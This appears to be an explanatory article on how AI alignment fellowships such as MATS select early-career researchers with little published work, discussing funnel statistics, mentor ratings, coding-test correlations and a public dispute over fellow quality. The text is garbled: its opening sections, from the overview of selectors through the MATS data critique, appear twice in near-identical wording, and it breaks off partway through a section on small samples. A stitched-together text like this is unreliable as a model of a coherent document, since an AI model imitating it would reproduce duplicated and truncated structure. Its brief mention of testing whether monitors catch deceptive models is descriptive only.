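# Selecting early-career alignment researchers who have little published output

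## Who selects newcomers to alignment research, and how

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to reduce the risk when the systems do not. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at small non-profits, universities and a few government bodies. Much of their work is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a model to behave deceptively and then test whether a monitoring system catches it. Some of the work is mathematics, and some is closer to policy analysis.

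Newcomers often enter through a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months in which they do research under an experienced researcher, called a mentor. Thousands of people apply, and many of them have published little or nothing. The fellowship MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) lists among its fellows undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers and technical managers from industry, and policy professionals changing field. Undergraduates have rarely had time to publish, engineers' best work is usually in their employers' private code, and physicists may have published papers only on physics.

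Frequent selection rounds make this worse. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, so a new round comes about every four months, while a paper can easily take a year from first experiment to conference acceptance. Even after the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of its fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. Selectors therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, such as references, blog posts, test scores and interviews.

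### The selectors

MATS is one of the most competitive full-time fellowships. Its summer 2026 cohort had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley with some in London. Fellows join a stream, which is one mentor or a small group of mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS staff design the filters, and mentors rank the applicants to their own stream and make the final choice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a fellowship that it launched in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Candidates don't need a doctorate, previous work in machine learning or published papers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic described a process that starts with an application and reference check, continues with technical assessments and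 interviews, and includes a research discussion. Constellation, an organisation with a shared research workspace in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews.

Part-time and training programmes ask for less. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs people with mentors for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and required no research experience, though mentors still choose whom to take. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. ARENA is a technical boot camp where people build engineering skills before they apply for mentored research. A 2026 forum post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, arranges the programmes in a grid by readiness, with MATS and the Anthropic fellowship on the top level, SPAR and ARENA one level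 below, and introductory courses below that. Its writer admits that the placings are impressionistic, but they match how the programmes describe themselves.

Funders such as the Transformative AI Fund, Coefficient Giving and Manifund also select people when they give individuals money for independent research or for time to learn. These grants don't have to involve a mentor, so the funder may have to judge the applicant from only a written proposal and a few references.

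Employers also select newcomers, both by hiring junior staff directly and by using fellowships as long job trials. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work at Anthropic full time. These selectors also overlap. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI mentor together at MATS in the "megastream", a group of mentors who share one application (MATS, *Summer 2026*). An applicant whom one programme rejects may therefore face the same selectors at the next.

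Weronika Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete such programmes in 2026.

### One application to MATS

Suppose a software engineer with no publications applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS (2026) estimated that the application form would take most people one to two hours. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more tracks, which are broad research areas that each contain several streams. This engineer chose Empirical, the track for experimental work on AI models.

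MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then used a language model to grade applications against fixed rubrics and calculated a composite score, a weighted sum of research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Applicants with high scores could apply to particular streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, invited some people to interviews or work tests, and drew up a ranked list. MATS made offers to those near the top of the lists and put others on a waitlist.

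The numbers at each step come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Had an interview, work test or other positive response from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
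| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first screen removed few people. The largest cut, 1,187 applicants, came at the composite score, before the streams began their own review. Mentors then left 615 of the remaining 804 off their lists. Odds also varied by track. Of the 1,683 people who chose Empirical, 107 received offers, or 6.4%; for Compute Infrastructure it was 6 of 277, or 2.2%. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.)

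Some applicants advanced despite middling composite scores. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who advanced because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and 133 whom MATS added after the language model recommended them for particular streams. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, runs a separate selection process.

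MATS changed the order of events for the winter 2027 round, which closed to applicants on 6 September 2026. MATS now describes these stages:

1. The general application asks for the applicant's background, two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, contact details for two references, and in some tracks a few further questions. It includes a 20-minute reasoning test of numerical literacy, probabilistic reasoning and spatial reasoning.
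2. Central evaluation follows. Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two standardised assessments, which cover research taste (judgement about what to work on and how) and technical implementation. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who advance then apply to streams and rank them. In the other tracks people go straight to choosing streams.
3. Mentors review the applications to their streams, often with interviews and work tests of their own, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants', and offers go out in early to mid-November for a January start.

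The biggest change for our engineer is in the second stage. In summer 2026 the research-taste test was optional for each stream and came late. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 of the 791 Empirical applicants at the stream stage took it. Now the test can come before any mentor reads the application. This gives mentors better-tested candidates, but applicants can now spend most of a working day on forms and tests and be rejected before a mentor sees their application.

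Applications for the summer 2027 MATS programme, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, open on 17 December 2026. As of early December, MATS had published these dates but still listed the winter stages, so the details may change.

MATS has become much harder to get into since its early rounds. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted a first-stage application, or about 7% of those who completed all the stages. In summer 2026, 5.7% received offers, which suggests that the fall has stopped for now, perhaps because the cohort grew, although the counts may not be strictly comparable. The lower rate isn't evidence that the fellows have got better or worse, because it only reflects applications growing faster than places, and the extra applicants could be strong, weak, or just better rehearsed.

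### The MATS selection data

Most of the numbers above come from MATS (2026), an analysis dated 10 May 2026. It contains 31 short studies covering five cohorts, the latest from summer 2026. It combines application records with mentors' evaluations of fellows, reviews of fellows' research plans, alumni publications and an alumni survey. Its purpose was to help design selection for autumn 2026. No other alignment fellowship seems to have published anything comparably detailed.

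It is also clearly a working document. It has no named author, though parts are written in the first person ("Things I'd recommend"), and MATS appears to have made no public statement about it. The text still contains notes on software faults, including one that was caught before it could silently empty the column recording which applicants the streams had ranked. It also mentions a "CLAUDE.md" file, which is used to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did some of the work.

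Some of the counts disagree. About 600 people advanced to stream review according to the overview, but 804 did according to the table above. This is partly because the 600 were the top scorers on the composite, and other people reached stream review by other routes or in other tracks. But the Empirical track alone also has two totals. It is 638 when counted by the furthest stage recorded for each person, and 791 when counted by whether the person had a list of streams they had applied to.

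Other written conclusions do not match the tables beside them. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The same table shows the share with doctorates dropping from 28% to 8% in a single round. The education levels for that round add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a change in the form may explain the drop. Elsewhere, the text describes a group with an average composite score of 2.12 as "clearly below" a cut-off of 0.00.

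I would not throw the analysis out over this, and neither should a reader.

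## Who selects newcomers to alignment research, and how

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to reduce the risk when they do not. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at small non-profits, universities and a few government bodies. Much of the work is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a model to behave deceptively and then test whether a monitoring system catches it. Some of the work is mathematical, and some is closer to policy analysis.

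Newcomers often enter the field through a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months in which they do research with an experienced researcher as their mentor. Thousands of people apply, and many of them have published little or nothing. The fellowship MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) says its fellows include undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers and technical leads from industry, and policy professionals changing field. Undergraduates have rarely had time to publish, engineers' best work is usually in their employers' private code, and a physicist may have published only on physics.

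Applicants also have little time to publish between selection rounds. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, so a new round comes about every four months, while a paper can easily take a year from first experiment to conference acceptance. MATS found that over 60% of its fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. Selectors therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, such as references, blog posts, test scores and interviews.

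### The selectors

MATS is one of the most competitive full-time fellowships. It planned its summer 2026 cohort for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley with some in London. Fellows join a stream, which is one mentor or a small group with a shared research agenda. MATS staff design the early filters, but mentors rank the applicants to their own streams and so largely decide who gets in.

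Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, launched its own fellowship in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Candidates don't need a doctorate, previous machine learning experience or published papers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic described a process with an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. Constellation, which runs a research workspace in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews.

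Part-time and training programmes require less of applicants. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs people with mentors for three months of remote work, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and required no research experience, but mentors still choose whom to take, and some projects are competitive. The most popular one in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. ARENA is a technical boot camp where people build engineering skills before they apply for mentored research. A 2026 forum post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, arranges the programmes in a grid by readiness, with MATS and the Anthropic fellowship at the top, SPAR and ARENA one level down, and introductory courses below them. The post's writer admits that the placings are impressionistic.

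Funders such as the Transformative AI Fund, Coefficient Giving and Manifund also choose people, giving individuals money for independent research or for time to learn. These grants need not involve a mentor, so the funder may have little more than a written proposal and a few references to judge by.

Employers also select newcomers, both by hiring junior staff directly and by using fellowships as long job trials. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work there full time. The groups that select newcomers overlap. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI mentor together at MATS in a coalition with a single shared application, which MATS's *Summer 2026* calls the "megastream". An applicant whom one programme turns down may therefore be judged by the same people at the next.

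Weronika Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete such programmes in 2026.

### One application to MATS

A software engineer with no publications who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would have filled in a form that MATS (2026) estimated would take most people one to two hours. They would have described their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more tracks, broad research areas that each contain several streams. They might have chosen Empirical, the track for experimental work on AI models.

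MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then graded the remaining applications with a language model, using fixed rubrics, and gave each applicant a score that was a weighted sum of research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Applicants with high scores could apply to particular streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, invited some applicants to interviews or work tests, and drew up ranked lists. MATS made offers to those near the top of the lists and put others on a waitlist.

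The numbers at each step come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Drew interest from a stream (an invitation to an interview or work test, or a ranking) | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
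| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first screen removed few people. The largest cut, 1,187 applicants, came at the composite score, before the streams began their own review. Mentors then left 615 of the remaining 804 off their lists. Odds also varied by track. Of the 1,683 people who chose Empirical, 107 received offers, or 6.4%; for Compute Infrastructure it was 6 of 277, or 2.2%. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.)

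Some applicants advanced despite middling composite scores. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 people who advanced because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and 133 whom MATS added after the language model recommended them for particular streams. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, runs a separate selection process.

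For the winter 2027 round, which closed to applicants on 6 September 2026, MATS set out these stages:

1. The general application asks for the applicant's background, two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, contact details for two references and, in some tracks, a few further questions. It includes a 20-minute reasoning test of numerical literacy, probabilistic reasoning and spatial reasoning.
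2. Central evaluation follows. Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two standardised assessments, which cover research taste (judgement about what to work on and how) and technical implementation. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who advance then apply to streams and rank them. In the other tracks people go straight to choosing streams.
3. Mentors review the applications to their streams, often with interviews and work tests of their own, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants', and offers go out in early to mid-November for a January start.

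The biggest change for someone like the engineer is in the second stage. In summer 2026 each stream could decide whether to use the research-taste test, which came late in the process. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 of 791 Empirical applicants at the stream stage took it. Now the test can come before any mentor reads the application. Mentors get better-tested candidates, but an applicant can spend most of a working day on forms and tests and be rejected before a mentor has seen their name.

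MATS opens applications for its summer 2027 programme on 17 December 2026, and the programme runs from 1 June to 20 August. As of early December, MATS had published these dates but still listed the winter stages, so the details may change.

Getting into MATS has become much harder since its early rounds. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who submitted a first-stage application, or about 7% of those who completed all the stages. In summer 2026, 5.7% received offers, which suggests that the fall has stopped for now, although the counts may not be strictly comparable. The acceptance rate fell because applications grew faster than places. This does not prove that the fellows are better, since the extra applicants could be strong, weak, or simply better rehearsed.

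### The MATS selection data

The summer 2026 counts come from MATS (2026), an analysis dated 10 May 2026 that contains 31 short studies covering five cohorts, the last of them summer 2026. It combines application records with mentors' evaluations of fellows, reviews of fellows' research plans, alumni publications and an alumni survey. Its purpose was to help design selection for autumn 2026. No other alignment fellowship seems to have published anything comparably detailed.

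It is also clearly a working document. It names no author, though it sometimes uses the first person ("Things I'd recommend"), and MATS appears to have made no public statement about it. It still contains notes on software bugs, including one that would have silently emptied the column recording which applicants the streams had ranked if nobody had caught it beforehand. It also mentions a "CLAUDE.md" file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did some of the work.

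Some of the counts disagree. In the overview, about 600 people advanced to stream review, but the table above has 804. This is partly because the 600 were the top scorers on the composite, and other people arrived by other routes or in other tracks. But even the Empirical track alone has two totals. It is 638 when people are counted by the furthest stage on record for them, and 791 when they are counted by whether they had a list of streams they had applied to.

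In other places, the written conclusions do not match the tables beside them. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports a growing share of applicants at bachelor's level, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The same table shows the share with doctorates dropping from 28% to 8% in a single round, but the education levels for that round add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a change in the form may explain the drop. The study of special routes describes a group with an average composite score of 2.12 as "clearly below" a cut-off of 0.00.

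The analysis is still worth using despite these slips, but its tables deserve more trust than its summaries. Results that recur across cohorts also deserve more trust than results from a single cohort. With 31 studies and no correction for the number of comparisons, a few of the single-cohort findings are probably flukes.

### Signals, outcomes and some statistics

A signal is anything observable about an applicant that a selector uses as evidence of future research quality, such as a coding test score. An outcome measure is what one checks the signal against, such as a mentor's rating during the programme. MATS has mentors rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission, and the analysis averages the four ratings on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

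The summer 2026 fellows had no such ratings when MATS ran the analysis. For that cohort, the main outcome is whether any stream ranked the applicant. A ranking is itself a selection decision, so a signal that predicts it predicts what mentors like in an application, and mentors may not like the right things.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. MATS mostly uses Spearman's version, which compares people's rank order instead of their raw scores. In MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on a commercial coding test correlated with later mentor ratings at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive cohorts. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

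The share of variance explained, or R squared, is the proportion of the variation in an outcome that one or more signals account for. With a single signal it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and reviewers' grades in one model for each cohort, as far as the records allowed, and explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentor ratings. The accompanying summary gives "<25%", which is true only of the first figure. The two higher figures are probably too high, because they come from 67 and 55 people and at least six predictors, and pure noise would explain around a tenth of the variance on average in models like these.

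AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 among all Empirical applicants. If you picked one applicant ranked by a stream and one ranked by none at random, the ranked applicant would have the higher score about 82% of the time. This doesn't mean that 82% of decisions were right. Among applicants who reached stream review, the AUC was 0.68, largely because the composite had already determined who got that far, so those left were more alike (an effect called range restriction).

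Research taste is harder to define. It means judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and when to change course. A researcher with good taste might cancel a month of planned training runs because an hour's check showed that no result could settle the question. In the summer 2026 test, applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, the "nanobot scenario", which was meant to measure some of this judgement. The exercise is better at testing how applicants choose problems than how they decide when to change course, because they only read about the project and don't carry it out.

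## What counts as turning out well

To find out whether a signal works, a selector has to compare it with a later result, and people in the field disagree about which result matters. They disagree partly because they want different kinds of researcher. The qualities a selector may want include research taste, skill at running experiments, understanding of AI risk (how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and what research might prevent one), and commitment to reducing that risk even when other work pays better.

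### The same applicants, ranked differently

People can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Suppose the software engineer who applied to MATS can build and test a monitoring system in two days, with clean code and reliable results, but has never thought much about why an AI system would evade a monitor. The engineer would be just as happy making models more capable. Another applicant, a philosophy graduate, has read about AI risk for five years and turned down a well-paid job to work on it. The graduate can explain why a model might behave well only while it expects someone to be watching, but would need a month and a lot of help to test the idea.

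An engineer might score 9 out of 10 for running experiments and 3 for understanding AI risk, while a graduate scores 4 and 8. A mentor who needs results by August might put 80% of the weight on experiments, which favours the engineer by 7.8 to 4.8. A funder paying for a year of unsupervised work might put 70% on understanding, since nobody will be there to correct a bad choice of problem. That favours the graduate by 6.8 to 4.8.

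MATS found that mentors in different families of streams valued different attributes when they ranked applicants. Mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, put most weight on mathematics and research skills. Those in control and oversight, which looks for ways to keep untrustworthy models in check, favoured software engineering and soft skills. In streams that measure what models can do, soft skills counted against applicants, though that may be chance.

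A candidate can also have taste without commitment. A doctoral student, for example, may have excellent judgement about which experiments to run but no interest in AI risk. A person can also decide to work on AI safety and then do the opposite, as in a case described in a comment on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most obviously influenced arrived uninterested in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to help OpenAI make its models more capable.

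Kidd became a co-director of MATS in 2022. In an early description of the ideal MATS applicant, Kidd asked for a grounding in alignment equal to an introductory course, experience of technical research, and strong motivation to reduce catastrophic risk. Kidd didn't mention research taste, and the form MATS mentors now use to rate their fellows doesn't mention it either, at least by name.

### Mentor ratings

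Mentor ratings are the best outcome measure MATS has soon after a programme ends, because a mentor has usually worked with a fellow for about three months and knows far more about them than an interviewer could. If mentors consider taste at all, they presumably count it under research execution, one of the form's four scores.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tested whether the four scores measure different things. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variance between people as possible, then the combination that captures most of what is left, and so on. The first component would account for about 25% of the variance if the four scores were unrelated, and all of it if they were interchangeable.

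The table below sets those results beside the average ratings from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating (out of 10) | Share rated 8 or higher | Variance in first component | Variance in second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | 21% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | 23% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | 22% |
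| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | 21% |

The first component weights the four scores almost equally, so it is close to a plain average. A share of 60% to 69% means that the scores have an average pairwise correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Mentors who give a fellow a high score on one measure tend to give them high scores on the others.

MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects every specific judgement about them. A mentor who is delighted that a fellow got a difficult experiment working may also rate the fellow highly on knowledge of AI safety, even if the two have never discussed the subject.

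But the abilities may really go together. Someone who has read a lot of alignment research knows which experiments have already failed, and someone who cares about the problem may work harder and learn faster. Differences between mentors could also produce the pattern. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, most mentors rate only one or two people. If some mentors score more generously than others, the four scores will rise and fall together across fellows, even if each mentor judges the four qualities separately.

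MATS's data can't separate these explanations, because the same mentor gives all four scores. To separate them, the mentor could score research execution while someone else, who hasn't seen that score, grades the fellow's written explanation of a risk from AI. If the two scores still agreed, the halo effect could not be the reason.

I also would not treat a prediction of the average as essentially a prediction of each score, as MATS does. Roughly a third of the variation in a typical score lies outside the first component. The second component seems to be more than noise, since it accounts for 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort, two to three times as much as the third in most of them. (MATS's written summary gives 10% to 15%, contradicting its own table.) It might separate technical ability from knowledge of AI risk and concern about it. Coding-test scores are weak evidence for this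 split. In summer 2025 they had correlations of −0.33 with both safety knowledge and mission alignment, but only about −0.1 with the two technical scores, domain skill and research execution. This is a guess, since each cohort has only around 100 fellows, and MATS is right to warn against reading much into the second component. Still, a selector who mainly wants people who understand AI risk may not find them by using the average rating.

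### Research plans, papers and jobs

Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. In principle, the grade should measure taste better than a mentor's rating does, because fellows have to explain in the plan which problem is worth working on and why. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the grades with mentor ratings and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. Even the highest explains only about 5% of the variance. The grades were practically unrelated to later papers, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

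MATS concludes that mentor ratings are a cleaner measure than reviewers' grades of fellows' plans. That may be right, but a weak correlation between the two doesn't show which is at fault. Reviewers may grade too inconsistently for the grades to predict anything, or the grades may measure something real that mentors don't reward. The winter 2026 cohort, whose grades had the weakest correlation with mentor ratings, was graded on a new rubric. MATS suggests that this rubric may measure how much a plan would reduce AI risk, which is different from how well a fellow carries out research. To find out whether inconsistent grading is the problem, MATS could have two reviewers grade the same plans independently and see how often they agree.

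An advantage of papers as a measure is that outsiders can count them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of alumni papers and citations, but describes publication as a narrow outcome. Publication is also slow. Of the summer 2024 fellows who didn't continue into the extension, a further period of funded research, 62% had at least one paper by spring 2026. For winter 2026 the figure was 14%, because those fellows had had only a few months. Among people who did the summer 2024 extension, 94% had published, typically three papers. They had more time and support, and MATS had probably picked the stronger fellows to continue, so it is hard to tell from the gap how much each contributed.

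Counting papers also favours some projects over others. A fellow who wants a paper within three months does best to choose a question with a measurable answer that reviewers will recognise as a contribution. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who has mentored at MATS, interned with the alignment researcher Owain Evans in 2017. Ngo says he spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and produced some blog posts. He believes the internship led to deeper thinking later, but it would count as a failure if judged by papers. He adds that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily recognise.

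MATS reports that in the two latest cohorts, reviewers' scores for an applicant's existing publication record were the strongest single predictor of later papers. A selector who defines success as publishing will therefore learn to prefer people who have already published. That may predict later papers accurately, but it gives little help in choosing among applicants who haven't published.

Jobs and funding are harder to track, and the main source is an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 responses. Alumni chose whether to reply, so people who had done well or stayed in touch were probably more likely to take part. Each cohort or extension group had 4 to 20 respondents, too few to compare the groups usefully.

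The employment figures also look wrong. The table lists all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier AI company, and 17 of them as working at an AI safety organisation. One person could count as both if an AI company's safety team qualifies, but the survey went out while the summer 2025 programme was still running or had only just ended, so it is hard to believe that all 18 had such a job. The written summary also gives a range of "50–80%+" for safety organisations, while no group in the table falls below 83%. I would ignore these columns until someone has checked the coding.

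In MATS alumni's accounts of how the program helped them, improved research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd also gave references from leading researchers as one reason many alumni succeed. Because MATS itself improves alumni's job prospects, their later jobs are a poor test of how well it selected them. A mediocre applicant who is admitted also gets the name on their CV, the contacts and perhaps the reference, and may get a good job because of them, which would make the selection look better than it was.

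Whether a job counts as a success also depends on the selector's views. A selector who thinks safety teams at AI companies do valuable work will count a place on one as a success, while one who thinks those companies are the main source of the danger may count it as a loss. Kidd has written that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many drop out, so a job soon after a fellowship is only an early sign either way.

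### The dispute over whether MATS fellows are improving

These differences became public in late 2025, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post mostly about getting more people to start organisations. Kidd mentioned that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling for the last few cohorts. Habryka said that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Habryka allowed that they might be better at machine learning than earlier fellows, but said they were worse contributors to the field.

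Kidd had no plots to hand but answered that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently increased, and also cited the falling acceptance rate. Habryka thought the acceptance rate supported the opposite view, because as places become more valuable, more people learn to look like whatever the programme rewards, and it becomes harder to tell who is good in a crowded pool. Habryka also guessed that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill, and asked whether anyone had broken the ratings down by mentor.

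Kidd largely agreed with this guess. Kidd wrote that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about carrying out research rather than strategic knowledge of AI safety, and that many of the technical mentors whom Habryka respects think fellows can learn strategy and taste on the job. Kidd saw this as "a feature, not a bug". But Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows, and expected that the average fellow now spends more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them.

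By this point Habryka and Kidd agreed about much of what had happened, but not about whether it was good. Habryka compared MATS to a hiring pipeline that supplies large organisations with line workers, when the field also needs people who can decide what is worth doing. Kidd thought demand for strategic understanding might rise again as AI takes over more of the experimental work. A year later, AI agents are doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, and Kidd's prediction looks like a good reason not to select only for the skills that mentors want this summer.

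Ngo had a different complaint, which was that most of the projects at the latest MATS poster session seemed shallow, though Ngo conceded that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. Ngo wasn't convinced that technical researchers need to care about existential risk, and was more interested in people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. For one recent cohort, Ngo had chosen fellows who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything. Habryka then narrowed the original complaint somewhat, writing that concern about existential risk was essential in someone Lightcone might hire, but that a programme devoted to understanding intelligence could also be exciting.

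The ratings in the table above give Kidd only limited support. When Kidd wrote, the averages for the three latest cohorts were flat, at 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. Any steady rise would have to be in cohorts before summer 2024, for which the analysis has no averages. The winter 2026 cohort, which came after the exchange, does look somewhat better. In that cohort, 40% of fellows were rated 8 or higher, against 25% in the previous one, a gap a little larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. MATS nonetheless describes the ratings as remarkably stable and sees no clear jump in quality.

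A flat average would not prove Habryka wrong either. Mentors may judge fellows against others they have recently worked with, so a 7 in 2026 could mean better work than a 7 in 2024. Mentors also choose their own fellows, so a high rating may mean only that a mentor got the kind of person they wanted. If a mentor who wanted a theorist leaves and one who wants an engineer arrives, both can be equally pleased with their fellows even though the programme now selects a different kind of researcher.

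An average can also hide opposite changes. If the two technical scores each rose by half a point while the scores for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment each fell by the same amount, the overall rating would not change, and Kidd and Habryka would both be right about the part they cared about.

The spread of quality within a cohort matters as well as the average. A fellow who took part in both an early cohort and the summer 2025 one thought that quality had slipped slightly. They remembered the early cohort as having a few people more impressive than almost anyone in the later one, but also more who were very incompetent. Better screening could produce that pattern by removing the worst applicants along with some unusual ones who would have done brilliantly. If a handful of people produce most of the important research, a programme could raise its average and still become less useful.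 Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that people who had been interested in AI safety for years had already applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer for later ones.

MATS could answer part of this with data it already holds, by publishing the four scores separately for each cohort and comparing ratings from mentors who took part in several cohorts. The halo effect would still blur the results, so a better test would have the same reviewers grade work from different cohorts, without knowing which cohort it came from, along with each fellow's short explanation of why the work matters.

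## Why it is hard to check whether a selection test works

The best-known result from MATS's analyses of its own selection concerns CodeSignal, the commercial coding test whose scores were almost unrelated to mentor ratings in three cohorts. In the same cohorts, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. The figures come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*:

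| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor rating | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

The intervals in the last column come from applying the standard formula to MATS's figures; MATS did not publish them. A 95% interval is roughly the range of true correlations that fit the data.

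MATS concludes that CodeSignal measures something its reviewers value but that doesn't carry over into the fellowship, and calls the lack of correlation "a robust finding". In its overview, MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be good advice, but these numbers alone aren't enough to justify it, because a test can help choose among applicants and still show no correlation with performance among the people it helped to choose.

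The link with admission is also partly circular. Reviewers in these cohorts probably looked at the scores, so the scores would predict admission even if they measured nothing useful. MATS recorded a zero for anyone who had cheated, so some of the AUC may only reflect that cheaters are rarely admitted.

### Small samples

Each of these cohorts is too small to provide much evidence on its own. In summer 2025, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.40, which would mean that good coders make distinctly worse fellows, to just above zero. A study needs about 194 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. With 70 people, the chance is below 40%.

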